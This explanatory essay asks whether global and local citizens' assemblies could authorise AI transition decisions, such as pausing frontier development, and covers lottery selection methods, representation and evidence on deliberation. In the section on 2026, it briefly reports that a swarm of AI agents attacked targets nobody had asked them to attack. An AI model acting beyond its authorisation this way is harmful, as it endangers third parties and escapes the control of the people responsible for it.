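# Global citizens' assemblies and public-input exercises as a source of legitimacy for AI transition decisions

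## What is a deliberative mini-public, and what would it mean for one to authorise an AI decision?

A deliberative mini-public is a small group of people, picked by lottery to mirror a larger population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and report a judgement. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, which meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. Governments have convened such bodies on same-sex marriage, abortion, town planning and climate policy. The OECD's database of mini-publics had 733 entries in October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes their use.

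Political theorists call selection by lottery sortition. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed a worldwide assembly chosen this way for AI, and others have since taken up the idea. It would deal with AI transition decisions, meaning choices about whether, how fast, by whom or on what terms very powerful AI is built and used. Asking such an assembly for its opinion raises few objections, but asking it to authorise a decision, that is, to give somebody the right to take it, raises many more. Some scholars doubt that mini-publics deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should turn from sortition and deliberation to lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

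### One assembly, from commission to reply

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected citizens met over three weekends. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes the panel as the first citizens' assembly held during an EU presidency.

A commissioner, here the presidency, first gives the assembly a mandate, consisting of a question, a timetable, a budget and sometimes a promise about what will happen to the report. The Belgian question, on the evolution of AI in Europe, was broad. Organisers then select members by lottery, usually in two steps. They invite a large number of people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Sixty members is fairly small, as national assemblies more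 often have about 100 to 150.

Members spend the first sessions learning about the issue by reading briefing papers and questioning researchers, interest groups and campaigners. They then discuss the issue, mostly in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop the most talkative people from deciding the outcome. Next, members draft recommendations, amend them together, and either vote on each one or work towards a text that everyone can accept. The report goes to the commissioner, who replies.

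Governments respond to assemblies' recommendations in very different ways. Irish assemblies convened in 2012 and 2016 took up marriage equality and abortion, and successful referendums and constitutional changes followed, as Landemore and colleagues recount. Some observers consider France's 2019 climate convention less successful. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a forum post from February 2025, cites it as a reason to expect no strong commitments from assemblies on AI. Choosing members by lottery and having them deliberate doesn't oblige a commissioner to act on their report, which is binding only to the extent that the mandate makes it so.

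### How an assembly differs from a poll, a survey and a referendum

Several other ways of consulting the public look similar to a deliberative mini-public. They differ in whether organisers draw the participants by lot, whether participants discuss the question with one another, and whether they decide anything.

| Process | Drawn by lot? | Discussion? | Decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Yes | Yes, ending in joint recommendations | Usually no; the commissioner decides |
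| Deliberative poll | Yes | Yes, but no joint text | No |
| Opinion survey | Often a random sample | No | No |
| Referendum | No; every eligible voter may take part | Not as part of the procedure | Yes, where the law makes the result binding |
| Alignment assembly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually no; the developer or government decides |

The deliberative poll is the format most similar to a citizens' assembly. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate, so the poll measures how their opinions change. An ordinary survey involves no deliberation. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to make room for safeguards. That figure leaves open how long the pause should last, who should verify it and what should end it. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*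 (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

"Alignment assembly" is the loosest of these terms. It covers public-input processes, often online, that aim to shape how AI systems behave or how people govern them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, uses the term for its own series of them. Some of these processes recruit a representative sample, while others let anyone join. Participants may only vote on each other's statements, without ever talking to each other.

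No row of the table has a plain yes in all three columns. A mini-public that authorised an AI decision would need a plain yes in each.

### Information, advice, a check, authorisation

Whether such a body's answer ought to settle the matter depends on its legitimacy, which can mean two things. Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to respect. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. A decision-maker can have either one without the other. A company with a popular chatbot might be widely trusted and still have no right to set the pace of AI for everyone else. An impeccably run assembly could have normative legitimacy but no perceived legitimacy, because nobody has heard of it.

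Evidence about trust therefore bears on only half of the problem. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that Taiwanese citizens' trust in their government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, and credits reforms that included new digital tools for participation. The finding comes from Audrey Tang, the minister who led much of that work, and much else changed in Taiwan over the same period, including the party in government. Even if the reforms caused the whole rise, an increase in trust cannot show what the government had a right to do.

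A mini-public might serve four purposes. It can show what a cross-section of people think once they have heard the evidence. Like the Belgian panel, it can give advice that the recipient is free to refuse. It can act as a check on those in power by examining what they did and publishing a verdict. It can also state in advance what a society values and how much risk it will bear. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post of August 2026, recommends the last two roles. The post would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. In an emergency, officials would act fast, but within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand.

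Those limits come close to the fourth thing, authorisation, because officials who stay within them can say they have permission. One Project's *How to Make AI* asks for full authorisation, by assemblies with "real authority to set binding goals and constraints". The most detailed version is American. Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) sketches a council of 100 randomly chosen people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three model constitutions (written statements of how an AI system should behave) from submissions by AI developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three. The council would therefore control what the government buys, but it could not permit or forbid the training of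 a model.

Frazier's design also shows that a council's authority would have to come from another body. Being chosen by lottery gives nobody the right to rule, and an assembly cannot pass on a right it does not hold. A parliament could grant that right by statute, states could grant it by treaty, or a company could grant it over its own products. In Ireland, voters authorised decisions on which the assemblies had advised. There is no global electorate to do the same, and it is disputed whether the agreement of a sample could stand in for everyone's consent.

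### The decisions at issue

The largest of these decisions is whether to pause the training of the most capable ("frontier") models, and when to resume it. For now, developers largely decide this themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the Claude developer Anthropic, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgement itself.

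Another case is the release of a dangerous model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI companies' one has no such overseer.

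Writing a model's constitution is a smaller matter, but it affects everyone who uses the model. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but none from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude.

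The remaining decision is how to share the gains. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, whose risks include mass job losses. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that would steer AI to benefit society. Landemore observes that in the statement society is a beneficiary with no part in the decisions.

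These cases differ in who could hand the decision to an assembly. Anthropic could, on its own, let an assembly write Claude's constitution, but no single company or government can give an assembly control over the pace of the whole field, because its rivals would still be free to keep developing AI at their own pace.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had sped up since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators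 working inside each company with an employee's access, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the call and made the same pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk also backed it, but later said that research would probably not slow, though companies could keep new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Governments were less supportive. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and his adviser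 David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering.

Sacks's answer left the choice with the companies, and critics objected to that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the industry will capture any evaluators without government force behind them. Austin wrote more bluntly in October, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice". She makes the same complaint about officials, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company leaders signed in late September, is a voluntary agreement that no legislature debated.

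Amodei has a partial defence, because he wants legislation too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him presenting voluntary coordination as something to do in parallel, since laws take time. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But he lists public deliberation among the good things that a slower pace would make time for, and he looks to companies and governments to set that pace.

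There is no stronger mandate for developing AI quickly than for developing it slowly. Months before the September calls, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris objecting to the race itself, in which he saw six people "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". The critics agree that a mandate is missing but disagree about who should supply it. Karpf looks to regulators with the power to punish, while Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, look to a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

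### The proposal for a global assembly on AI

That essay revived a June 2023 plan by Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, was then advising OpenAI on a programme of public input. Sorota was a researcher at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative, and Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. A month before the plan, Altman had told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator comparable to the agency that approves drugs, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI utopianism, had agreed. Landemore and her colleagues noticed that neither man mentioned the public, although Altman had once described a global deliberation involving all humans as his "dream scenario".

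Under their plan, a global assembly would seek consensus on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would run alongside it and write policies for their own political and legal settings, and online tools would gather views from far more people than any assembly can seat. The United Nations would commission the process, as the most likely source of global legitimacy. Separate groups would handle its design and management. They would include specialists in AI and in participatory democracy, as well as former assembly members, with a balance between the global North and South.

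Each of the precedents the 2023 article relies on covers only part of its design. Ireland's assemblies worked inside one state whose voters could ratify the outcome. The global climate assembly of 2021 was an online pilot on the sidelines of a UN conference. Taiwan's mass consultations used Polis, software that finds points of agreement among large numbers of participants, but did not choose those participants by lottery. The nearest match is the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans with national panels and a multilingual platform that drew 5 million visitors. The EU's lawmaking institutions backed that conference, whereas the UN has no comparable power to turn a report into law. Landemore and colleagues do not say what would oblige a state or a company to honour the bill of rights, so the plan as written provides for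 advice on a very large scale.

Organisers have since built parts of it. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024, alongside a UN summit, with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among others. Patel and Wilson (2025), who are among the people setting it up, wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the assembly would begin with climate and take up AI in early 2026. In February 2025 Missions Publiques, a French organisation, announced a coalition for citizens' assemblies on AI with Yale and Stanford. By the summer of 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that counts the Global Citizens' Assembly among its supporters, was pressing for citizen deliberation within the UN's talks on AI governance. That September the campaign was still running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

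In August 2026 Landemore wrote that with a few years in hand she would still choose the full process, held in person in as many countries as possible. But she worried that the world may not have that long, and proposed starting with a quick online consultation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly complains that political institutions in general move too slowly. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that some delay could help, because making room for deliberation might slow things down just enough for a decision to gain legitimacy and take safety into account.

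## How can a few hundred people be chosen to represent the world?

A global assembly on AI would need a fair sample of humanity. National organisers usually start from a list of addresses or voters, but no such list covers the world. National lists also tend to miss refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), a case study of the first worldwide citizens' assembly. Some global organisers have instead held a separate meeting in each country, while others have picked places on a map at random and looked for people who live there.

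### Separate meetings on the same day

The Danish Board of Technology, which organises public discussion of technology policy, coordinated World Wide Views, the best-known series of separate meetings. On 26 September 2009, ahead of the Copenhagen climate summit, about 4,000 people in 38 countries met for a day, usually in groups of around 100. Local partners recruited them to reflect the make-up of each country. All participants read the same booklet, discussed the same questions at small tables with a facilitator, and then voted. A second climate round in June 2015 involved about 10,000 people in 76 countries.

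Holding separate meetings in each country avoids most of the need for interpreters and lets local partners select participants from whatever registers they have. But participants in Brazil never have to answer objections from participants in India. World Wide Views, which used this format, produced national votes that analysts could compare rather than a joint text. Its meetings lasted one day, which left little time to learn about a technical subject.

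### The 2021 Global Assembly

John Dryzek, a political theorist at the University of Canberra, had been arguing for a single global assembly since at least 2011. In 2020, he and a large group of colleagues published a proposal in *Science* for one on genome editing. It would bring together at least 100 lay people from around the world, alongside national deliberations. Like AI research, gene editing can move to whichever country permits it, so national rules have limited effect.

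A year later, a coalition of civil-society groups put the idea into practice on climate rather than genes, for COP26, the UN summit in Glasgow. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes the lottery. An algorithm drew 100 points on the globe using a NASA database of population density, so a crowded city was far more likely to get a point than a desert. The organisers then looked for a community organisation near each point to act as host. Each host had to find about four to six candidates, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, because this also reaches people with no phone or formal address. A second lottery then picked one person for each point from the pool of 675 candidates, so that the group matched the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

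Members' recorded education levels matched the population well. About 32% had never attended school or had left before age 12, against a target of 32.5%. People who had stayed in education to age 20 or beyond were somewhat overrepresented, with 21% of the seats compared with 16% of the population.

The recruitment behind those figures was less random than planned. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the assembly through surveys, observation and 48 interviews. Nicole Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but the team reported its faults in detail. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, but some members called their hosts friends or knew them from language courses or campaign groups. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places. A host in a Latin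 American city thought it unsafe to approach strangers and said that candidates had to be people one already knew. One of the founding partners defended the results by saying that "perfection is the enemy of the good". Even so, in some places a resident with no link to the host's circle had almost no chance of a seat.

Members met online for 68 hours between October and December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones. Mellier and Wilson (2023), who both helped organise the assembly, recall in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that every member could speak in their first language. The hosts interpreted live or found someone who could, and translated the learning materials. Curato and colleagues counted at least 13 languages, while Participedia gives more than 30. English was the common language, and 64% of members needed an interpreter.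 The quality of interpretation varied widely. Some members spoke at length but their interpreter passed on only a single sentence, and one South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter adding opinions the speaker had not expressed. Technical terms caused particular trouble, which would matter at least as much in an assembly on AI.

Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. Each received US$600, a little under $9 an hour, and some spent it on equipment or on finding a safe place with a working connection. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Yet of the 100 members planned, 99 took part and 98 stayed to the end, according to the organisers' own report, Global Assembly (2022). The hosts probably deserve much of the credit for so few leaving,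 as they opened their offices to members, provided equipment and in at least one case bought a member new clothes.

The organisers raised $972,535 of their $1.2 million target, mainly from charitable foundations, with £100,000 from the Scottish Government. That is about $9,800 per member, although some of the money paid for other activities. At the same rate, an assembly of 1,000 would cost nearly $10 million.

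The members wrote a People's Declaration and approved it clause by clause, by simple majority. It called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement and to outlaw ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had endorsed the assembly, and members presented a first version of the declaration on the summit's opening day. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy, and Mellier and Wilson also judge that its institutional impact was limited. No government or UN body had agreed in advance to consider its recommendations, and its question, how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, was so broad that the answers did not match anything under negotiation. Nearly all the members valued the experience, but many grew more pessimistic after watching the summit.

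An assembly whose members match the world's demographics may not reproduce its disagreements. At recruitment, 32% of members said that climate change was not a global crisis, close to the 33% in the organisers' benchmark survey. But Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. The sceptics may have changed their minds or kept quiet, or some may never have held a firm view, since several hosts had struggled to find any sceptics. The experts' choice of evidence may also have contributed. An assembly on AI could likewise include the right proportion of people who oppose a slowdown and still hear little from them.

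### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

Patel and Wilson planned for the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly to take up AI in early 2026, but it spent those months on food and climate. In March, while that assembly was finishing, supporters of a similar process for AI had got as far as a two-hour online workshop, which Connected by Data co-hosted.

The new lottery still drew points on a map and relied on local hosts to find candidates, but it changed the odds of selection. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* lists maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, a minimum of 60 countries and a slightly higher allowance for the places most vulnerable to climate change. The organisers drew the points in September 2025, and hosts had until the end of the year to find five to ten candidates each. The 105 members met online for 14 three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026.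 Democracy Without Borders says they came from 60 countries.

The 2021 assembly's organisers had hoped that the next one would have 1,000 seats and give members more time to deliberate. The second assembly, in 2026, had fewer seats than that, and its members had 42 hours, 26 fewer than in 2021.

Its political connections were better. Brazil, which chaired the climate summit of November 2025, launched a Citizens' Track to link local assemblies and the global one to the negotiations. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised ordinary people "a direct, formal role" in shaping climate policy, but a press release is weak evidence that they got one. The members produced 22 calls to action. The organisers planned to promote the results through a cultural campaign and a coalition of supportive institutions, neither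 of which can amend a negotiating text. The first full climate summit since the assembly reported takes place in November 2026, so it is too early to say much about uptake.

### Drawing a panel from volunteers

Both global assemblies, like national ones, chose their members from a pool of people who had already agreed to take part. The organisers draw the panel from this pool subject to quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats and 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

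Volunteer pools don't mirror the population. If graduates volunteer twice as readily as everyone else, a lottery that gives every volunteer the same chance will select too many graduates. Quotas correct this, but they require giving some volunteers better odds than others. A poorly designed selection algorithm can make the odds far more unequal than the quotas require, and leave some volunteers with almost no chance.

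In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (*Nature*, 2021), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues describe leximin, a method that draws a whole panel at once instead of filling seats one by one. A panel is valid if it meets every quota. A lottery gives each valid panel a probability, and a volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of all the valid panels that include them. Leximin searches for the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible. If several lotteries do equally well, it breaks the tie by making the next smallest chance as large as possible, and so on.

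Suppose, for example, that a panel has two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, one of them young and the other old. Six people volunteer: a young woman, an old woman, a young man and three old men. Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas: the young woman with one of the old men, or the old woman with the young man. If the organiser tosses a coin between the two kinds, each old man has a chance of 1 in 6. Leximin would choose the first kind three times out of four. The old men, the old woman and the young man would then each have a chance of 1 in 4, and the young woman would have 3 in 4 because no old man can serve without her. No lottery can raise the lowest chance above 1 in 4.

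Leximin is therefore fair to volunteers. It does nothing for people who never entered the pool, as a simple product shows:

chance of a seat = chance of an invitation × chance of accepting it × chance of selection from the pool

Leximin controls only the last term. Suppose that 55% of a population want AI development to slow down, but only 4% of them accept an invitation to join an assembly, compared with 5% of everybody else. Supporters of a slowdown would then be a minority of the pool, at 49.4%, before the lottery begins. Quotas on age, sex and education would correct this only if those traits explained the difference in willingness. If supporters of a slowdown are less likely to volunteer within every one of those groups, a panel can meet all its quotas and still underrepresent them.

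The Global Assembly's quota on climate attitudes was a partial remedy, and an AI assembly could copy it if there were reliable worldwide figures on what people think of AI. In a 2020 paper, Flanigan and three colleagues suggested another, which is to estimate how likely each kind of person is to accept an invitation and then favour volunteers from reluctant groups. This works only for traits the organisers have recorded. In 2021, selection also began before anyone could accept or refuse, because a host decided whom to approach. AI developers have also had problems with recruitment when they consulted the public.

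A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos and colleagues found that, in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Organisers usually keep substitutes in reserve, often chosen by guesswork. Their method estimates each member's risk of leaving from past data, then chooses the set of substitutes that should best restore the quotas. On real assembly data, it restored the balance better than the usual rules of thumb and needed fewer substitutes.

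### What 100 seats can show, and what 1,000 can

Suppose nobody refuses and every person on Earth has the same chance of being chosen. With 100 seats and 8.2 billion people, that chance is about 1 in 82 million. The population shares below come from Curato and colleagues, except the last row, which shows an imaginary small country.

| Country | Share of world population | Expected members, 100 seats | Expected members, 1,000 seats | Actual seats in 2021 |
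|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.2% | 18 | 182 | 18 |
| India | 17.8% | 18 | 178 | 18 |
| United States | 4.3% | 4 | 43 | 5 |
| A country of 5 million | 0.06% | 0.06 | 0.6 | – |

A country with share *s* of the world's people has a 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ chance of getting at least one seat in a randomly drawn assembly of *n* members. For a country of 5 million, such as Ireland or New Zealand, that chance is about 6% with 100 seats and about 46% with 1,000. Luck matters for much larger countries too. In the 2021 draw, Singapore, with fewer than 6 million people, got a seat, while Japan and Mexico, each with more than 120 million, got none. Haiti and the Pacific islands also got none, although they are among the places most exposed to climate change.

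A small panel is also an imprecise measure of opinion. If the world is evenly split on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for a random sample of 100, and about 3 points for 1,000. Quotas narrow the margin somewhat when opinions vary with the traits the quotas cover.

This becomes a practical problem when an assembly decides by simple majority, as the Global Assembly did. If 55% of the world holds a view, a random panel of 100 will show a majority for it about 82% of the time. About 5% of panels will tie, and about 13% will show a majority the other way by chance. A panel of 271 would show the correct majority 95% of the time, and one of 1,000 almost always. A small assembly could instead adopt only recommendations that win, say, two-thirds of the votes, which makes an accidental majority much less likely to affect the outcome.

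These figures describe members' opinions when they join the assembly. After weeks of evidence and argument, members are supposed to differ from the public, and their votes are then an estimate of what the world would think if everyone had gone through the same process. There is a separate dispute about whether members can agree to anything on everyone else's behalf.

Adding seats to a panel reduces random error but does not correct bias in the pool from which members are drawn. In the earlier example, where supporters of a slowdown had shrunk to 49.4% of the pool, a panel of 100 has about a 42% chance of reflecting the true majority. A panel of 1,000 has only about a 35% chance, because it matches the distorted pool more closely. Money for a global assembly on AI might therefore be better spent on careful recruitment at 300 points than on hasty recruitment at 1,000.

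### Seats for people or seats for states

Giving every person an equal chance is the obvious rule for a lottery, but the world usually organises itself by country. In the UN General Assembly, for example, each state has one vote. An assembly on that model would have 193 members, one from each UN country, and somebody from Tuvalu would be over 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as somebody from India. The 97 least populous countries would hold a majority of the seats with less than 5% of the world's people.

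States have a claim to representation because they sign treaties and would have to enforce any agreement on AI. Small countries also have reason to fear a body in which two countries hold over a third of the seats and most others hold none. The 2026 assembly's caps and its minimum of 60 countries were a compromise, but a cap reduces the chance of selection for people in the most populous countries. If India's share entitled it to 19 of the 105 seats and the cap were ten, each Indian would have about half the normal chance of being chosen.

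The extra weight given to climate-vulnerable places would be hard to copy for AI. A climate assembly can base that weight on exposure to floods and drought, but there is no agreed list of the people most vulnerable to AI. They might be clerical workers in rich countries, or people in poor countries who have no say over models trained abroad. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of selection, Americans would have only four or five seats in a hundred, although many of the leading developers are American. The US government could easily dismiss the outcome as foreign interference. Giving more seats to the countries that build AI would address that complaint, but it would reward the people who already have the most influence over the technology.

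Including members from countries without free speech is also difficult. China, Russia and Iran together had 21 seats in 2021. Some hosts in authoritarian states found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event. Regional organisers took legal advice on paying their hosts, because official approval for such an activity could take a year or more. Curato and colleagues withheld even their interviewers' names, because these would have revealed the interviewees' countries.

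A member in that position may repeat the official line, and nobody else in the discussion can tell. Secret ballots protect a vote but not a remark on a video call, especially when the host who found the member is also interpreting. If 18 members from one country all felt bound to follow their government and the other 82 split evenly, the 18 would decide the result. Leaving such countries out would be worse for most purposes, because an assembly on the pace of AI without anyone from China could hardly claim to speak for the world. Organisers could at least publish the votes by region, using regions large enough to hide individuals, so readers could see whether a result depended on one bloc.

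### The case for local assemblies instead

Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, think the effort should go into local and regional deliberation instead of a global assembly. In early 2025 they argued in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that deliberation is most likely to lead to action at those levels, near the communities where AI systems are in use.

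The record of the global assemblies gives plenty of support to people who favour local ones. A city council can promise to respond to an assembly of its residents, which nobody at the Glasgow summit had done for the global assembly. Local organisers often have a register of residents to select from and seldom need to work in 13 languages. Residents can also question the people who run a particular system, such as a police camera network or a tutoring program in schools. At the March 2026 workshop on AI, Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the DiploFoundation, stressed the related principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them.

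Some decisions about AI, however, cannot be made locally. Patel and Wilson reply, in effect, that the power to shape AI is global, so public influence has to be global too. A town's residents will live with the effects of a frontier model trained on another continent even if the town refuses a data centre or keeps chatbots out of its classrooms.

Local and national assemblies may also give outsiders little weight. The Global Assembly's organisers cite Climate Assembly UK, whose members ranked global fairness 19th out of 26 principles. That is a single case, and a low rank needn't mean indifference, but the worry is still reasonable for a decision like pausing AI development. Assemblies in 20 countries could each conclude, after careful thought, that AI should slow down and that their own country must not be the first to do it. Combining their reports would not produce an agreement, whereas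 members of a single global assembly would have to face the conflict and propose terms.

The right kind of assembly depends on the decision. Local assemblies suit questions about how a community uses AI, and Verhulst and Chwalisz are probably right that most AI questions people face in daily life are like this. Decisions about the pace of frontier development need an assembly that includes people from competing countries, even if it is harder to recruit and no one is obliged to listen to it.

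The 2021 organisers tried to combine the two. Anyone could hold a community assembly of three to eight hours using the same materials as the main one, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. These events had no lottery, and the organisers admit they still need better ways to collect the results and connect them to the main assembly. When fundraising fell short, they prioritised the 100 seats and had less to spend on everyone else.

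## Which AI decisions can ordinary people judge well in such a body?

An assembly chosen by fair lottery can still judge badly. Members may learn too little, defer to the most confident speaker or talk one another into extreme positions. Researchers have tested for these problems mainly on familiar political issues such as immigration and health care, and only occasionally on AI.

Testing whether people judge well requires a standard of good judgement. Luskin, Sood and colleagues propose one in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022): the opinion a person would hold after unlimited information and reflection, which they think would best fit that person's own values and interests. They concede that nobody can observe this opinion. Researchers therefore measure things such as gains in knowledge, changes of mind and whether members thought the discussion was fair. These ought to accompany good judgement,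 but a panel could do well on all of them and still reach a foolish conclusion.

### What deliberation does to knowledge and opinion

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, brought a random sample of 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Groups of about 13 discussed 47 policy proposals with a moderator, using briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. The voters also questioned panels of experts. Before and after the event, each voter privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over the same period but did not take part.

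On 26 of the proposals, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the researchers found large shifts away from these extremes. Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans also rose by 13 points, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14, according to *America in One Room*, published by NORC, the research organisation that recruited the sample.

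The more moderate opinions seem not to have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes them as a short-run effect and asks students to discuss why participants went back to their old views. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, concludes that mini-publics have clear short-run effects on their members, but that it is uncertain how long these last. This would be a problem for an assembly whose conclusions were meant to govern AI for years. Members who vote for a strict limit on risk may no longer support it a year later, and a developer that dislikes the limit would have good reason to ask them whether they still do.

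Knowledge is easier to measure. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* uses the lottery for Lisbon's citizens' assembly as a natural experiment and finds that two full days of meetings raised members' political knowledge. Reading alone may not have the same effect as taking part. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier experiments that separated the two, people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs reviewed 100 studies and found too few on participatory processes without a deliberative design to draw robust conclusions about them. The good results of deliberative polls therefore can't be assumed to apply to online exercises in which people vote on statements about AI without discussing them.

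At least one controlled experiment has tested deliberation about AI itself. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll on three possible government uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. Participants learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them overall, though less so for parole than for the other two. The control group makes it unlikely that outside news caused the change. But because that group saw no materials, the experiment cannot show whether participants were responding to better understanding or to a favourable slant in the materials.

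### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) raised a well-known objection to deliberation based on group polarisation, the tendency of people who discuss an issue to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments members hear support that view, and those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

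*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members also agreed more with their own group, and the two cities ended up further apart.

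Luskin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 21 deliberative polls. They put each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated polarisation for every small group on every issue:

polarisation = (group average after − group average before) × *S*

Here *S* is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.7 to 0.8 scores +0.1, and one that moves from 0.7 to 0.6 scores −0.1. The researchers also measured whether opinions within a group became more alike, and whether groups moved towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no strong or routine effect of any of these kinds. On average, groups became very slightly more moderate and moved very slightly away from the views of their advantaged members.

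James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, is a co-author, so it helps that other evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss American fiscal policy, and its results are also inconsistent with a general law of polarisation. Sunstein himself had accepted in 2000 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. He attributed this to their unusual setting, in which organisers supply material that presents competing claims on each issue.

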